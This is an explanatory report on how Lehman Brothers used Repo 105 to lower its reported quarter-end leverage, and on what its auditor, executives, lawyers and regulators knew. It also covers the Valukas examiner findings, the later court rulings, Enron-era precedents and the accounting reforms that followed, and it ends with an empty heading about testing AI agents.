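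The timing of the Repo 105 transactions is stronger evidence than their cost that Lehman wasn't using them to meet a funding need. A firm that needs short-term funding needs it throughout the quarter. Lehman's outstanding Repo 105 fell from $49.1 billion at the end of one quarter, in February 2008, to about $23 billion on April 7, then rose to $50.38 billion at the end of the next quarter, in May. On May 21, one employee wrote to Amin that "anything that moves is getting 105'd".

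### The internal limits

Lehman had rules meant to prevent such jumps. In July 2006 it limited Repo 105 for bonds to $17 billion, which it described as "1x leverage", and Repo 108 for shares to $5 billion. Its tangible equity at the time was $17.4 billion. Since net leverage falls by *R*/*E*, removing assets equal to all its equity would lower the ratio by one. Lehman later raised the combined limit from $22 billion to $25 billion.

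Two further rules limited how much Lehman could increase its use of Repo 105 at the end of a month. Under the 80/20 rule, the amount outstanding on any day was supposed to be about 80% of the month-end amount. Under the 120% rule, the month-end amount was not supposed to exceed 120% of the daily average. With an average of $25 billion, for example, Lehman could have at most $30 billion at month-end. To justify the $50.38 billion it had at the end of May 2008, it would have needed about $40 billion outstanding throughout the month.

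Grieb said the timing rules were meant "to make sure there was a legitimate business purpose". Valukas thought they were more likely meant to keep the transactions from attracting notice, since Lehman would have had no reason to ration them if they made business sense. A limit alone is weak evidence of this, because banks limit many legitimate activities. But Lehman seems to have based this one on how far Repo 105 could lower its reported leverage, which is hard to explain if the transactions were mainly for funding.

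Lehman broke all three rules. It exceeded the overall limit at every quarter-end from mid-2007, by about $25 billion in both February and May 2008. It missed the 80% level in most months, including every month that ended a quarter. It exceeded the 120% level at every quarter-end after the first quarter of 2006. The finance controller who had complained about the banks' terms wrote that the firm was "decent at this, not great".

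In March 2008 Bart McDade, the head of Lehman's share-trading business, took charge of reducing the balance sheet and recommended that the executive committee cap Repo 105. When a colleague asked in early April whether he knew about the practice, he replied, "it is another drug we r on". Lehman's quarter-end Repo 105 volume still rose in May. McDade became president in June and authorised a reduction, and by July 29 the amount outstanding was $14.5 billion.

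## Judging the total: Lehman's auditor, directors and disclosures

A single Repo 105 deal barely changed Lehman's reported leverage. To see whether the programme could mislead investors, someone had to add up every deal outstanding at the end of a quarter. Lehman's finance staff did this routinely. Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, knew about the accounting policy that allowed the deals. Its directors and the lawyers who advised on its public filings did not know the deals existed.

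### Who had the figures

Martin Kelly became Lehman's global financial controller on December 1, 2007. Four days later Anuraj Bismal, of the balance sheet group, told him by email that Lehman had ended its financial year with $38 billion of Repo 105. On February 28, 2008, a day before the next quarter closed, Bismal expected the quarter-end total to be $40 billion or slightly more. A week later he put it at $48 billion. The final figure was $49.1 billion.

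In April Bart McDade asked for a daily scorecard, which included a column showing the amount of Repo 105 in each part of the business. Staff sent it to McDade and to Lehman's last three chief financial officers: Christopher O'Meara (until December 2007), Erin Callan (until June 12, 2008) and then Ian Lowitt.

Andrew Keller, a partner at Lehman's disclosure counsel, Simpson Thacher & Bartlett, told Valukas he had always assumed that Lehman treated repos as loans, because that was the general rule and Lehman stated it in the notes to its accounts. Those notes were part of the filings he was helping to prepare, so he was relying on a statement he would have needed to question. If he had wanted to ask about an off-balance-sheet item, he would probably have gone to Ryan Traversari, Lehman's senior vice president for external reporting. Traversari knew about Repo 105 and its effect on the balance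 sheet but did not mention it to Keller.

Between May 29 and June 5, 2008, Lehman gave presentations to the rating agencies Moody's, Fitch and Standard & Poor's. It argued against a downgrade partly by saying it had cut its assets and leverage. It did not mention Repo 105. Fitch downgraded Lehman anyway, from AA− to A+. Lehman then sent Fitch another presentation for a possible appeal, claiming its "lowest leverage ratios since becoming a public firm".

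Regulators did not know about the programme either. An examiner from the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw Lehman's savings bank, completed two reviews before the bankruptcy without learning of it.

| | What they knew about Repo 105 | Their part in Lehman's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | The policy, the purpose and the firm-wide total | Prepared the accounts and filings |
| Chief financial officers | That the programme existed; staff sent them the totals, which they said they did not know or recall | Oversaw and certified the reports |
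| Ernst & Young | The accounting policy; a Lehman employee raised the practice with the firm in June 2008 | Audited the annual accounts and reviewed the quarterly ones |
| Board of directors | Nothing, by the directors' account | Oversaw the managers and, through the audit committee, the accounts |
| Simpson Thacher | Nothing | Advised on what the filings had to disclose |
| Rating agencies and regulators | Nothing | Used the figures to rate or supervise Lehman |

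### How far the total exceeded the threshold

Ernst & Young's working paper set the threshold for reopening the books at a change of 0.1 in net leverage, whether items caused it "individually, or in the aggregate". In November 2007 Lehman had $23.1 billion of tangible equity, so a single $1 billion Repo 105 deal would have lowered net leverage by 1/23.1, or about 0.04, less than half the threshold. A reviewer who judged each deal separately could have passed 38 of them as immaterial, though together they would have lowered the ratio by about 1.6.

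The paper's typical figure of $1.8 billion fits Lehman's equity a year earlier. As equity grew, the amount rose too:

| Quarter-end | Tangible equity ($ billion) | Amount that moves net leverage by 0.1 ($ billion) | Repo 105 ($ billion) | Repo 105 as a multiple of that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 13 |
| November 2007 | 23.1 | 2.3 | 38.6 | 17 |
| February 2008 | 25.7 | 2.6 | 49.1 | 19 |
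| May 2008 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 50.4 | 19 |

The programme far exceeded the threshold even before Lehman expanded it. Lehman's internal limit for bonds was equivalent to about one point of net leverage, ten times the change for which the firm would reopen its books.

William Schlich, who had led Ernst & Young's work for Lehman, told Valukas that the 0.1 threshold was Lehman's, not the auditor's, and that Lehman used it to decide when to reopen and adjust its books. When Valukas asked what effect on net assets Ernst & Young would have considered material, Schlich said the firm had no fixed rule and that it depended on the facts and circumstances.

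Both of his arguments had merit. A company may reopen its books over an error too small to matter to investors, so its threshold for reopening them is not a legal test of what it must disclose, and no single number defines materiality. But in the same working paper, Ernst & Young noted that rating agencies analysed net leverage and that Lehman included it in its earnings releases. And if materiality depends on the facts, an auditor has to establish them, including how much Repo 105 was outstanding at year-end and why.

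### The netting grid

Ernst & Young also came across Repo 105 in the netting grid, a longer document in which Lehman listed the ways it reduced its balance sheet. In November 2007 Marie Stewart, the head of accounting policy, sent Kelly the latest version and told him that Ernst & Young was reviewing it. In a short passage, Lehman stated that its policy permitted it to record repos as sales if they met certain conditions in SFAS 140.

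Netting usually means setting two debts against each other. If Lehman owed a bank $10 billion under one repo and the bank owed Lehman $9 billion under another, due on the same day, Lehman could report only the $1 billion difference. The accounting rules allowed this if the two sides had agreed to settle that way and met several other conditions. Valukas stressed that Repo 105 was different because the bank did not owe Lehman a matching sum of money. Lehman's staff nevertheless called the Repo 105 amounts "nettings", which made the practice sound more routine than it was.

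An auditor could decide whether Lehman's policy was acceptable by checking the passage in the grid against SFAS 140. The answer would be the same whether a bank had $1 billion of Repo 105 or $50 billion. The auditor would need to assess separately how much the policy had changed the published accounts. Ernst & Young would not give Valukas an opinion on whether the volume was material.

### Whether the total mattered to outsiders

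Eileen Fahey, an analyst at Fitch, told Valukas that moving $40 billion or $50 billion of securities off the balance sheet at the end of a quarter would be material, however easy they were to sell. When he described a typical deal to her, she said it "sounded like fraud". Diane Hinton of Standard & Poor's said her agency would have wanted to know about such transactions. S&P took the figures for its leverage calculation from Lehman's public filings and tracked the ratios only at quarter-end, when Repo 105 use was at its highest. She would not say whether the information would have changed the rating, which also depended on other factors.

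Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 2009, said the programme would have been "a huge issue" if Lehman had been a bank under its supervision. Arthur Angulo, a New York Fed official, thought it went beyond acceptable balance-sheet management. The New York Fed's general counsel, Thomas Baxter, said he knew in general terms that firms dressed up their accounts at the end of a month or quarter, but he did not recall this being an issue at Lehman.

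Others were less concerned. Peter Nerby of Moody's would have wanted to know about a reduction of that size, but his agency considered net leverage of limited use and paid more attention to measures of risk. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the SEC's supervision of investment banks, said his group would not have taken the volume of Repo 105 as a sign that something was terribly wrong, because the group did not rely much on leverage figures. But it also did not monitor what Lehman told investors.

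Kaushik Amin, who ran one of the Lehman units that used Repo 105 most, called the transfers "completely irrelevant". He argued that they involved liquid securities and did not change how Lehman's risk appeared to outsiders. His argument has some merit, since holding $50 billion of government bonds for an extra week is far less risky than holding $50 billion of mortgages. But Lehman still had to buy the bonds back and bore the risk that their price would fall. In June 2008 Dominic Gibb, a colleague, warned Kelly that an internal measure of assets at risk left out securities in Repo 105. He wrote, "we are understating what we have at risk by a material amount".

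Most of the outsiders who considered the information important said so after Lehman collapsed, when few people would have wanted to call it unimportant. Evidence from before the collapse is more reliable. Analysts asked about leverage on Lehman's earnings calls, and the company used its net leverage ratio to argue against a downgrade. Lehman's treasurer, Paolo Tonucci, wrote in September 2007 that the ratio "was intended to reflect the methodology employed by S&P".

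### How a correct entry can leave a report misleading

Valukas thought the disclosure claims did not depend on SFAS 140. The table shows why, using the annual report for 2007.

| Part of the report | If Repo 105 met SFAS 140 | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Followed the rule on sales | Left out about $38.6 billion of debt |
| Note on repos | Wrong, because it described repos as financings and Lehman had recorded these as sales | Also wrong about how Lehman had recorded them |
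| Management's discussion | Left out a promise to pay tens of billions of dollars within days | Left out debt due within days |
| Net leverage | Calculated from a balance sheet that followed the rule, but without saying that temporary deals had lowered it | Too low |

An accountant who approved recording a transaction as a sale would have decided only how to classify that transaction. Someone else would still have had to read the whole report and judge whether investors could understand Lehman's financial position from it.

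Lehman could have dealt with much of the problem by disclosing in a few sentences that it had recorded $38.6 billion of repos as sales, that it had to buy the securities back within days, and that its net leverage would have been 17.8, not 16.1, without this accounting. Analysts would then have used the higher figure, and Lehman would have paid extra for the deals for no benefit. Valukas concluded that the programme could help Lehman only if the public did not know about it. An approver can therefore ask whether a transaction would lose its purpose once the company explained it to investors. If it would, the explanation is probably material.

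### What Lehman told analysts

On the earnings call of March 18, 2008, Callan said Lehman was trying to give analysts "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet". She indicated that it had reduced leverage by selling assets and would continue to do so. Lehman's own figures do not fit this explanation well, since its net assets rose from $373 billion to $397 billion during the quarter. Net leverage fell from 16.1 to 15.4 because tangible equity grew by $2.6 billion and Lehman had $10.5 billion more in Repo 105 than three months earlier.

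Her claims were better supported in June. Lehman's net assets fell by $69 billion in the second quarter, while its Repo 105 total rose by only $1.3 billion, so other changes accounted for nearly all of the reduction. But on June 9 a Merrill Lynch analyst asked her how she would answer critics who thought Lehman had sold only the assets that were easiest to sell. She gave examples of real estate loans it had sold and did not mention that it had also moved $50 billion of its most liquid securities off its books for a few days. Analysts were also comparing Lehman's leverage with that of other banks, and one wrote that it would be by far the lowest in the industry after a planned share issue.

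A week later Lowitt, now chief financial officer, took a question about whether Lehman had made its sales evenly through the quarter or mostly near the beginning or end. He said they "were spread over the whole quarter". Repo 105 outstanding had doubled in the quarter's last month, from $24.7 billion on April 30 to $50.4 billion on May 30. His answer is hard to reconcile with the accounts, because either the Repo 105 deals were sales, as Lehman had recorded them, and a large part of its sales came at the end of the quarter, or they weren't sales and Lehman had left the debt off its balance sheet.

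### Matthew Lee's warning

Matthew Lee, who reported to Kelly, thought that Lehman was using Repo 105 to improve its credit rating and that the public did not know how leveraged the firm was. He told Valukas that Lehman had informed investors that it had reduced its balance sheet but had not said how, and asked, "If you don't say anything, is that disclosure?"

On June 12, 2008, Lee told Ernst & Young about Lehman's use of Repo 105, according to *not again* (2010), a blog that reprints passages from the examiner's findings. The second quarter had already ended, and Lehman had announced its preliminary results three days earlier, but it did not file its quarterly report until July 10. Ernst & Young therefore had four weeks to ask for the total, compare it with the published leverage, and raise the matter with the audit committee. The total would have been easy to get, since Lehman's staff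 tracked it daily.

Ernst & Young did not tell the audit committee about the Repo 105 programme or Lee's allegations. Valukas found enough evidence to support a malpractice claim over this failure. The auditor could have reported Lee's allegations without believing them. The committee could then have questioned Kelly or Lowitt, who both already knew about Repo 105, and asked the disclosure counsel for advice.

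### What the executives said

Kelly had been worried about Repo 105 since he became controller. He told Valukas that he raised it with Callan several times, and later with Lowitt. He said he told both that Repo 105 was large, that its use rose sharply at the end of each quarter, that he believed no competitor still used it, and that it could damage Lehman's reputation if outsiders found out. He also went through the accounting requirements with Callan. In December 2007 Stewart wrote to a colleague that Repo 105 was now "a conversation at the CFO level" and was better discussed in person than by email.

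Callan remembered one conversation with Kelly, in late February or March 2008, in which they agreed that he would find out whether Lehman was the only bank using such deals and, if so, make sure the practice was appropriate. He would also consult Ernst & Young and some of Lehman's business units. She could not recall whether he had reported back, and suggested that the near-collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March had pushed the matter aside. She did not specifically remember Kelly warning her about Lehman's reputation, but did not dispute his account. Kelly had the impression that Callan understood his concerns and allowed the programme to continue. He found it somewhat reassuring that senior managers seemed to know about it.

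Callan told Valukas that she had thought the total was "twenty something" billion dollars. But on March 27, McDade's assistant had sent Callan papers for the next day's executive committee meeting. Repo 105 was on the agenda, and the figure of $49.1 billion was on the first page of one document. She attended the meeting, and McDade recalled discussing Repo 105 there. Callan signed the quarterly report on April 9.

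O'Meara's account changed between interviews. In August 2009 he said he knew Repo 105 reduced the balance sheet, but that he was not close to the issue. In September he could not recall anyone telling him that it would reduce the balance sheet or leverage. He also denied setting the cap on Repo 105 use, but a 2006 internal presentation attributed the cap to him and to Ed Grieb, the controller before Kelly. Grieb said he, O'Meara and another finance executive, Gerard Reilly, had to agree on any change. In August 2007, when Lehman was considering Repo 105 and a credit derivative for its mortgage assets, O'Meara told Reilly the plan was to do both "if all checks out fine with legal and accounting".

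Callan signed the annual report for 2007, although O'Meara had been chief financial officer for that whole year. Valukas found evidence that O'Meara gave her a certification to support her own. In July 2008 Kelly asked Callan for a similar certification for the second-quarter report, because she had left the post soon after the quarter ended. An officer who relies on a predecessor's certification is trusting that person to have disclosed anything unusual.

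Lowitt said he had known about Repo 105 for many years and knew that Lehman used it to meet balance sheet targets. He did not recall its volume or the decision in mid-2008 to reduce it. But on June 17, about three weeks before Lehman filed the second-quarter report, Reilly had emailed him a chart of the totals for the last three quarter-ends.

Fuld said he did not remember Repo 105. He told Valukas that he had not known Lehman treated any repos as sales, and that he would have been concerned to learn the firm was temporarily removing assets from its balance sheet. The papers for the March meeting had been sent to him too, and his assistant forwarded them to other executives. But he does not seem to have attended, and his lawyer said he did not use a computer and could not open attachments on his BlackBerry.

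The strongest evidence against Fuld comes from McDade, who said that in June 2008 he took Fuld through a document with the quarter-end totals and told him the firm should cut its use of Repo 105 to $25 billion. McDade said Fuld knew about the accounting and understood that the cut would put pressure on traders. But in his first interview, McDade had denied knowing that Repo 105 ever exceeded $20 billion. Four months later he acknowledged that he had known its volume and had ordered the reduction. Even if his later account is accurate, the June conversation shows only that Fuld knew the totals before the July report, not that he knew them when Lehman filed its reports in January and April.

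Valukas left it to a court to decide which witnesses to believe. But he remarked on the "collective lack of memory" among the chief executive, a chief operating officer and three chief financial officers about a $50 billion programme that appeared in many documents.

### The claims and the auditor's defence

Compliance Week reported that Valukas thought the decisions that led Lehman into crisis might have been permissible business judgements, but that the decision not to disclose their effects gave grounds for claims. Valukas found enough evidence for a court to conclude that Fuld was at least grossly negligent in causing Lehman to file misleading reports. Gross negligence is far more serious than an ordinary mistake, but does not require an intent to deceive. Valukas found a similar claim against O'Meara. The claims against O'Meara and Callan also covered their failure to tell the board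 about Repo 105. Valukas also found a colorable claim against Lowitt, but did not name any outside directors.

The negligence claim against Ernst & Young covered Lehman's 2007 annual report, the two quarterly reports for 2008, and the firm's silence towards the audit committee. The firm replied, in a statement reported in Accountancy Age's *E&Y “negligent” in Lehman audits, report claims*, that its last audit was for the year to November 2007 and that, in its opinion, Lehman's accounts for that year were fairly presented under US accounting principles.

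That defence is strongest for 2008, when Ernst & Young did only quarterly reviews. The firm could also argue that the main omission was in a part of the annual report it had not audited. An auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes, but not management's discussion, where Valukas thought Lehman should have disclosed its promise to buy the securities back.

But the reply does not address the figures for the year Ernst & Young did audit. Repo 105 was $38.6 billion on that year's balance sheet date, about 17 times the amount that would have changed net leverage by 0.1. In the notes, which Ernst & Young did audit, Lehman said it treated its repos as financings. Ernst & Young knew from Lehman's accounting policy that Lehman did not treat all of them that way.

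## Holding approvers responsible: court rulings and rule changes

In a criminal trial in the 1960s, a jury convicted three auditors who had used much the same defence as Ernst & Young, that the accounts followed accepted principles.

### Auditors who followed accepted principles

In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Carl J. Simon* (Friendly, 1969), the appeals court upheld the convictions of Carl Simon and two colleagues, who had audited Continental Vending Machine Corporation for the year to September 1962. Continental had lent about $3.5 million to an affiliate, Valley, which had lent roughly the same amount to Continental's president, Harold Roth. Roth used the money in the stock market and could not repay it. The balance usually fell before the end of Continental's financial year and rose again afterwards, as Lehman's reported assets later did around quarter-ends.

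Before they signed the accounts, the auditors learned that Valley could not repay Continental. They agreed to accept securities as collateral, about 80% of which were Continental's own shares and convertible debentures. This collateral had the same weakness as the Raptors, because it would lose value when Continental was in trouble. The note in the accounts described the collateral only as marketable securities worth more than the net debt. The net figure subtracted about $1 million that Continental owed Valley, but the two debts could not be offset because Valley had pledged Continental's notes to two banks.

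| February 15, 1963, $ million | Valley's debt | Collateral | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After netting, as in the note | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Without netting | 3.9 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| Without netting or the securities that prosecutors said were tied up elsewhere | 3.9 | 2.0 | −1.9 |

Ten days later the collateral was worth $395,000.

Eight leading accountants testified for the defence that, apart from the netting error, the note was consistent with accepted principles. The defence asked the judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if the auditors had wilfully departed from those principles. He refused, and Friendly agreed. Friendly wrote that accounting principles set out what an accountant should do in the usual case, when there is no reason to doubt that the company's managers are honest. These auditors, however, knew that the president had been taking the company's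 money.

The ruling is limited because the experts had cited no specific rule allowing the auditors to leave these facts out, only the need for honest judgement. Prosecutors also had to prove that the auditors knew the accounts were false, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. The trial judge said he would have taken a more lenient view than the jury. He fined Simon $7,000 and his colleagues $5,000 each, and sent nobody to prison.

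### What the Enron courts decided

Fastow pleaded guilty in 2004 to two counts of conspiracy to commit fraud and received a six-year sentence. Two of Enron's internal approvers also pleaded guilty, Causey to securities fraud and Glisan to conspiracy. In May 2006 a jury convicted Lay and Skilling. Skilling's 19 counts included conspiracy, securities fraud, insider trading and making false statements to auditors. Lay died before he could appeal, so the court vacated his convictions.

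Both men had argued that Enron's lawyers and accountants had approved its deals. American courts give weight to this argument only if the defendant told the adviser all the important facts, asked for advice in good faith and then followed it. Even then, relying on the advice is only evidence that the defendant did not intend to deceive. A jury that believed Skilling had lied to Andersen could hardly accept that he had relied on its approval in good faith.

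In 2010 the Supreme Court rejected one of the prosecution's theories against Skilling, that he had deprived Enron of his honest services. It limited that crime to bribes and kickbacks, and prosecutors had alleged neither. An appeals court still upheld all his convictions in 2011, because it found overwhelming evidence of securities fraud. His sentence later fell from 24 years to 14.

The honest-services theory had already failed in the Nigerian barge case. A jury convicted four Merrill Lynch bankers of conspiracy and wire fraud in 2004, but an appeals court reversed those convictions two years later. It did so on the grounds that the Enron employees who arranged the deal were pursuing Enron's own goal of higher reported earnings, and so had not deprived the company of their honest services. The reversal did not depend on whether the barge deal was a real sale. The court also cleared one banker,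 William Fuhs, for lack of evidence, and upheld the convictions of another, James Brown, for perjury and obstruction.

In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction after its staff destroyed Enron papers as an SEC investigation approached. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the instructions had let jurors convict on much less culpability than the law required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), prosecutors had to show that the firm was conscious of wrongdoing and had a particular official proceeding in mind. Andersen had given up auditing public companies almost three years before the reversal. Because the case concerned the destruction of documents, neither the verdict nor the reversal settled whether the firm had been right to approve Enron's accounts.

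Investors also sued the banks that had helped Enron. In 2007 an appeals court refused to let them sue as a class. It held that the banks had not deceived Enron's shareholders under securities law, because they had no duty to tell those shareholders what they knew. At most, the court found, the banks had aided Enron's fraud, and private investors cannot sue over that. The ruling protected banks that had not settled, including Merrill Lynch and Barclays. Citigroup, JP Morgan Chase and the Canadian bank CIBC had already agreed in 2005 to pay investors a total of more than $6 billion. The Supreme Court ruled similarly in an unrelated case in 2008.

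The banks therefore won because they were not the ones who had spoken to investors, without any finding that the prepays were lawful. The SEC can sue those who assist a fraud, and in 2003 it had settled with Citigroup, JP Morgan Chase and Merrill Lynch over their Enron deals, though none of them admitted wrongdoing.

### The 2011 ruling on Repo 105

No prosecutor charged anyone over Repo 105, and the SEC brought no case. The most detailed court decisions come from lawsuits by investors. In July 2011 Judge Lewis Kaplan decided which of their claims against Lehman's officers, underwriters and auditor could proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so he did not find that anyone had broken the law.

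Kaplan addressed the question Valukas had left open and held that the investors had not described any violation of SFAS 140. They had pointed to Lehman's duty to buy the bonds back, but he found that the larger haircut meant Lehman had not kept effective control of them. They had also argued that the deals had no business purpose, but Kaplan considered this irrelevant because the standard depended only on who controlled the assets. Finally, they had objected that Lehman's legal opinion was English, but he found nothing in the standard that required an American one. These findings did not address whether Lehman's London subsidiary owned the bonds that the New York companies sent it.

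The investors' main claim survived anyway. Kaplan held that accounts can comply with every specific rule and still break the general requirement to present a company's condition accurately. The D&O Diary's *Lehman Brothers Credit Crisis Related Securities Suit to Proceed* (2011) quotes his view that a "repetitive, temporary, and undisclosed reduction of net leverage" at each quarter-end was enough for a claim. He also thought Lehman's note describing repos as financings could be misleading even if SFAS 140 required Lehman to record these particular repos as sales.

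The defendants argued that the effect on leverage was immaterial:

| Defendants' argument | Kaplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Lehman had warned that its balance sheet might be larger between reporting dates | The warning did not mention transactions that temporarily lowered net leverage |
| It had accurately reported total leverage | Lehman itself called net leverage the more meaningful ratio |
| The deals equalled only about 6% of total liabilities | No single percentage decides materiality |
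| It could have sold the same bonds outright | A real sale would have lasted, because Lehman would not have had to buy the bonds back |

He also considered Lehman's threshold of 0.1 for reopening its books. He wrote that a company cannot set its own duties under securities law, but that the threshold was some evidence of what an investor would consider important. This partly answers Ernst & Young's point that the threshold was only Lehman's.

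Lehman's officers said they had honestly believed the transactions were proper because Ernst & Young had approved the accounting and Linklaters had written its opinion. Kaplan replied that this did not address the investors' central complaint, which was that Lehman had used the transactions together, at the end of every quarter and in growing amounts, to make its finances look better. The approvals concerned only whether the transactions and their accounting were permissible in themselves.

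Kaplan did reject one claim that resembled part of Valukas's analysis. The investors said that Lehman should have disclosed its duty to buy the bonds back because it affected the firm's liquidity. He dismissed this because, by their own account, Lehman would be exchanging cash for bonds that were almost as easy to use as cash. He objected to how they had pleaded the effect on liquidity, which did not affect their claim over leverage.

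Most of the claims against Ernst & Young failed too. An audit report is an opinion, so the investors had to show that the firm did not believe its opinion or knew that the opinion had no reasonable basis. Hamilton (2011) reports that Kaplan did not treat the Linklaters letter as a warning sign, because it dealt with sale accounting, not with whether the accounts were misleading. Only the claim over the report for the second quarter of 2008 survived. Going Concern quotes Kaplan's reasoning that if Matthew Lee had told Ernst & Young about the $50 billion, the firm was arguably on notice that the published balance sheet might be misleading. In Accounting Today's *Judge Dismisses Claims Against E&Y Over Lehman Audits*, the firm said it was pleased with the ruling and expected to defeat the remaining claim.

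### The charts in the auditor's files

Four years later Kaplan had much more evidence. The investment group Starr and a housing charity were suing Ernst & Young separately. Starr had bought about $200 million of Lehman shares on June 12, 2008, the day Lee spoke to the firm. Kaplan (2015), in *Retirement Housing Foundation et al v. Richard S. Fuld et al*, dismissed the plaintiffs' state-law claims but refused to dismiss the federal ones without a trial.

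The strongest new evidence was a set of balance sheet reports that Lehman prepared each quarter and sent to Ernst & Young. According to the investors, each report contained a chart of Repo 105 volume, which rose sharply at the end of the quarter and fell within days. Another chart showed how much the deals lowered net leverage at the end of each of the previous seven quarters. The auditor had therefore received the deals' total volume, timing and effect on leverage, as well as the policy on individual deals.

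Ernst & Young replied that nobody could prove its staff had read those pages or had any duty to read them. Its audit plan used the reports only to compare each line of the balance sheet with the previous year's. Kaplan thought a jury could still infer from the charts that the firm had information strongly suggesting the accounts were misleading.

Martin Kelly, Lehman's controller, had also met William Schlich of Ernst & Young and allegedly discussed the volume of Repo 105 and its rise at quarter-end. Schlich testified that they met after Lehman filed its annual report on January 29, 2008, while Kelly remembered only that it was between December and February. The date mattered because investors who had relied on the annual report could use the conversation as evidence of what Ernst & Young knew when it signed only if the meeting took place before the filing, when the firm could still have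 acted on what it learned.

Ernst & Young also argued that its audit opinion could not be misleading because it disclosed its basis, the firm's belief that it had followed auditing standards. Kaplan called this argument "too clever by half". Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about how it was formed. Investors who read an audit opinion will assume that the auditor made a meaningful inquiry before giving it.

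Ernst & Young had a better case on causation. It argued that worry about Lehman's real estate caused the run that destroyed the bank and that Repo 105 played no part. Kaplan thought this argument might well succeed at trial. Law360's *In Re*, a list of reports on the case, records that Starr and Ernst & Young settled in January 2016, so no jury decided Starr's claims.

The other major cases also ended without a verdict. *Lehman Brothers Holdings*, by the investors' lawyers BLB&G, reports that Ernst & Young agreed in 2013 to pay the main group of investors $99 million, on top of $516 million from settlements with Lehman's officers, directors and underwriters. A settlement like this shows what the parties would pay to avoid the risk and cost of a trial. The D&O Diary pointed out in 2011 that the officers' liability insurance was running down fast, which gave them a reason to settle even if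 they thought they would win.

New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young in December 2010, accusing it of helping Lehman mislead investors and seeking the return of more than $150 million in fees. The title of SEC Actions' *The NYAG's Suit Against E&Y: Substance v. Form* fairly describes the dispute. The firm settled in 2015 for $10 million without admitting wrongdoing. In Britain, the Accountancy and Actuarial Discipline Board closed its inquiry into Ernst & Young's work for Lehman's London subsidiary in 2012, after concluding there was no realistic prospect of a tribunal finding against the firm.

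### Who controls an entity and who bears its losses

US standard-setters replaced the 3% test in 2003. Under the new rule, equity below 10% of an entity's assets was presumed to be too little, and equity of 10% or more did not automatically count as enough. If the equity was insufficient, the company that would bear most of the entity's expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to consolidate the entity.

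If the sponsor guarantees the $97 million loan to the SPE with $3 million of outside equity, the outside investor bears the first $3 million of any loss and the sponsor bears the rest. In a simplified case where the assets have a one in ten chance of losing $20 million, the average loss is $2 million. The outside investor bears $0.3 million of that and the sponsor bears $1.7 million, or 85%, so the sponsor must consolidate the SPE. Under the old test, it could have kept the SPE off its books if the outside investor was in control.

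Some banks soon got around this rule as well by selling an outsider a small note that would absorb just over half of a vehicle's expected losses, while keeping the risk of a much larger loss themselves. Since 2010, a company has had to consolidate an entity if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and a potentially significant share of the losses or gains. It must also keep reviewing whether it meets this test. Under this rule, finding another $6.6 million of equity for Chewco would not have been enough on its own, because a reviewer would also have had to weigh Enron's guarantee of the $240 million loan and ask who really ran the partnership.

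The newer test calls for more judgement. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl formed a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta is managing the construction and will lease the site for an initial four years. It has also promised to compensate the venture, up to a limit, for a fall in the site's value if Meta leaves during the first 16 years. Meta does not consolidate the venture. Because the guarantee exposes Meta to losses, the result of the test depends largely on whether Meta's role gives it power over the activities that matter most. The publicly announced terms do not show that Meta's accounting is wrong, but a reviewer has to read the ownership agreement, the leases and the guarantee together.

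### Disclosure, lawyers and auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, largely in response to the collapses of Enron and WorldCom. Under the act, the SEC required companies to explain off-balance-sheet arrangements that were reasonably likely to have a material effect on their finances. Reviewers now had to consider how a lawful arrangement might affect the company later, as well as whether it belonged on the balance sheet. The rule was in force throughout Lehman's last years but did not expose Repo 105. Managers still had to decide whether the effect was material. In 2020 the SEC stopped requiring a separate section on these arrangements and told companies to cover them in their general discussion.

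The act also led to a rule for lawyers who work on SEC filings. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The SEC also proposed making lawyers resign and notify it if the board did nothing, but never adopted that requirement. The duty to report helps when a company doesn't respond to its lawyers' concerns, as apparently happened to Andrews & Kurth at Enron. It would have done little at Lehman, because Simpson Thacher knew nothing about Repo 105.

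A standard introduced after Enron required auditors to understand the business rationale for significant transactions that were unusual or outside the normal course of business. The investors in the 2015 case argued that Repo 105 was such a transaction. Lehman's quarter-end Repo 105 total had risen from $13 billion in the second quarter of 2004 to $50 billion four years later. Ernst & Young replied that an auditor's job was to obtain reasonable assurance about the accounts, not to second-guess a client's business decisions. The settlement did not resolve the dispute.

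In 2014 the US audit regulator strengthened auditors' duty to examine significant unusual transactions. Auditors must now take specific steps to identify these transactions, read the underlying documents and evaluate whether a deal's purpose, or lack of one, suggests the company is misreporting its finances. An auditor following those steps would have had to ask why Lehman paid more for Repo 105 than for an ordinary repo.

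### Repos after 2011

In April 2011 the Financial Accounting Standards Board removed the test that Lehman had used to classify Repo 105 as a sale. A company that must buy back the same or similar securities before they mature now keeps them on its balance sheet, whatever the size of the haircut.

The amendment left sale accounting in place for repos that ended on the day the bonds matured. MF Global, a brokerage that failed in October 2011, had used such repos to buy about $6 billion of European government bonds. The board ended sale accounting for these repos in 2014.

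Companies can still lawfully reduce their balance sheets for a few days, for instance by lending less at the end of a quarter. Measuring leverage by average assets over the quarter makes this less effective. If a bank with Lehman's $27.2 billion of tangible equity removes $50 billion of assets for the last seven days of a 91-day quarter, its net leverage on the last day falls by about 1.8. Its average assets fall by only $3.8 billion, which lowers its average net leverage by 0.14.

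Large American banks now calculate their regulatory leverage ratios mainly from daily averages, but a published balance sheet still describes a single day. In September 2010, six months after Valukas's report, the SEC proposed requiring companies to also disclose their average and maximum short-term borrowing for each quarter, but it never adopted the rule.

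## Testing whether AI agents refuse unlawful transactions

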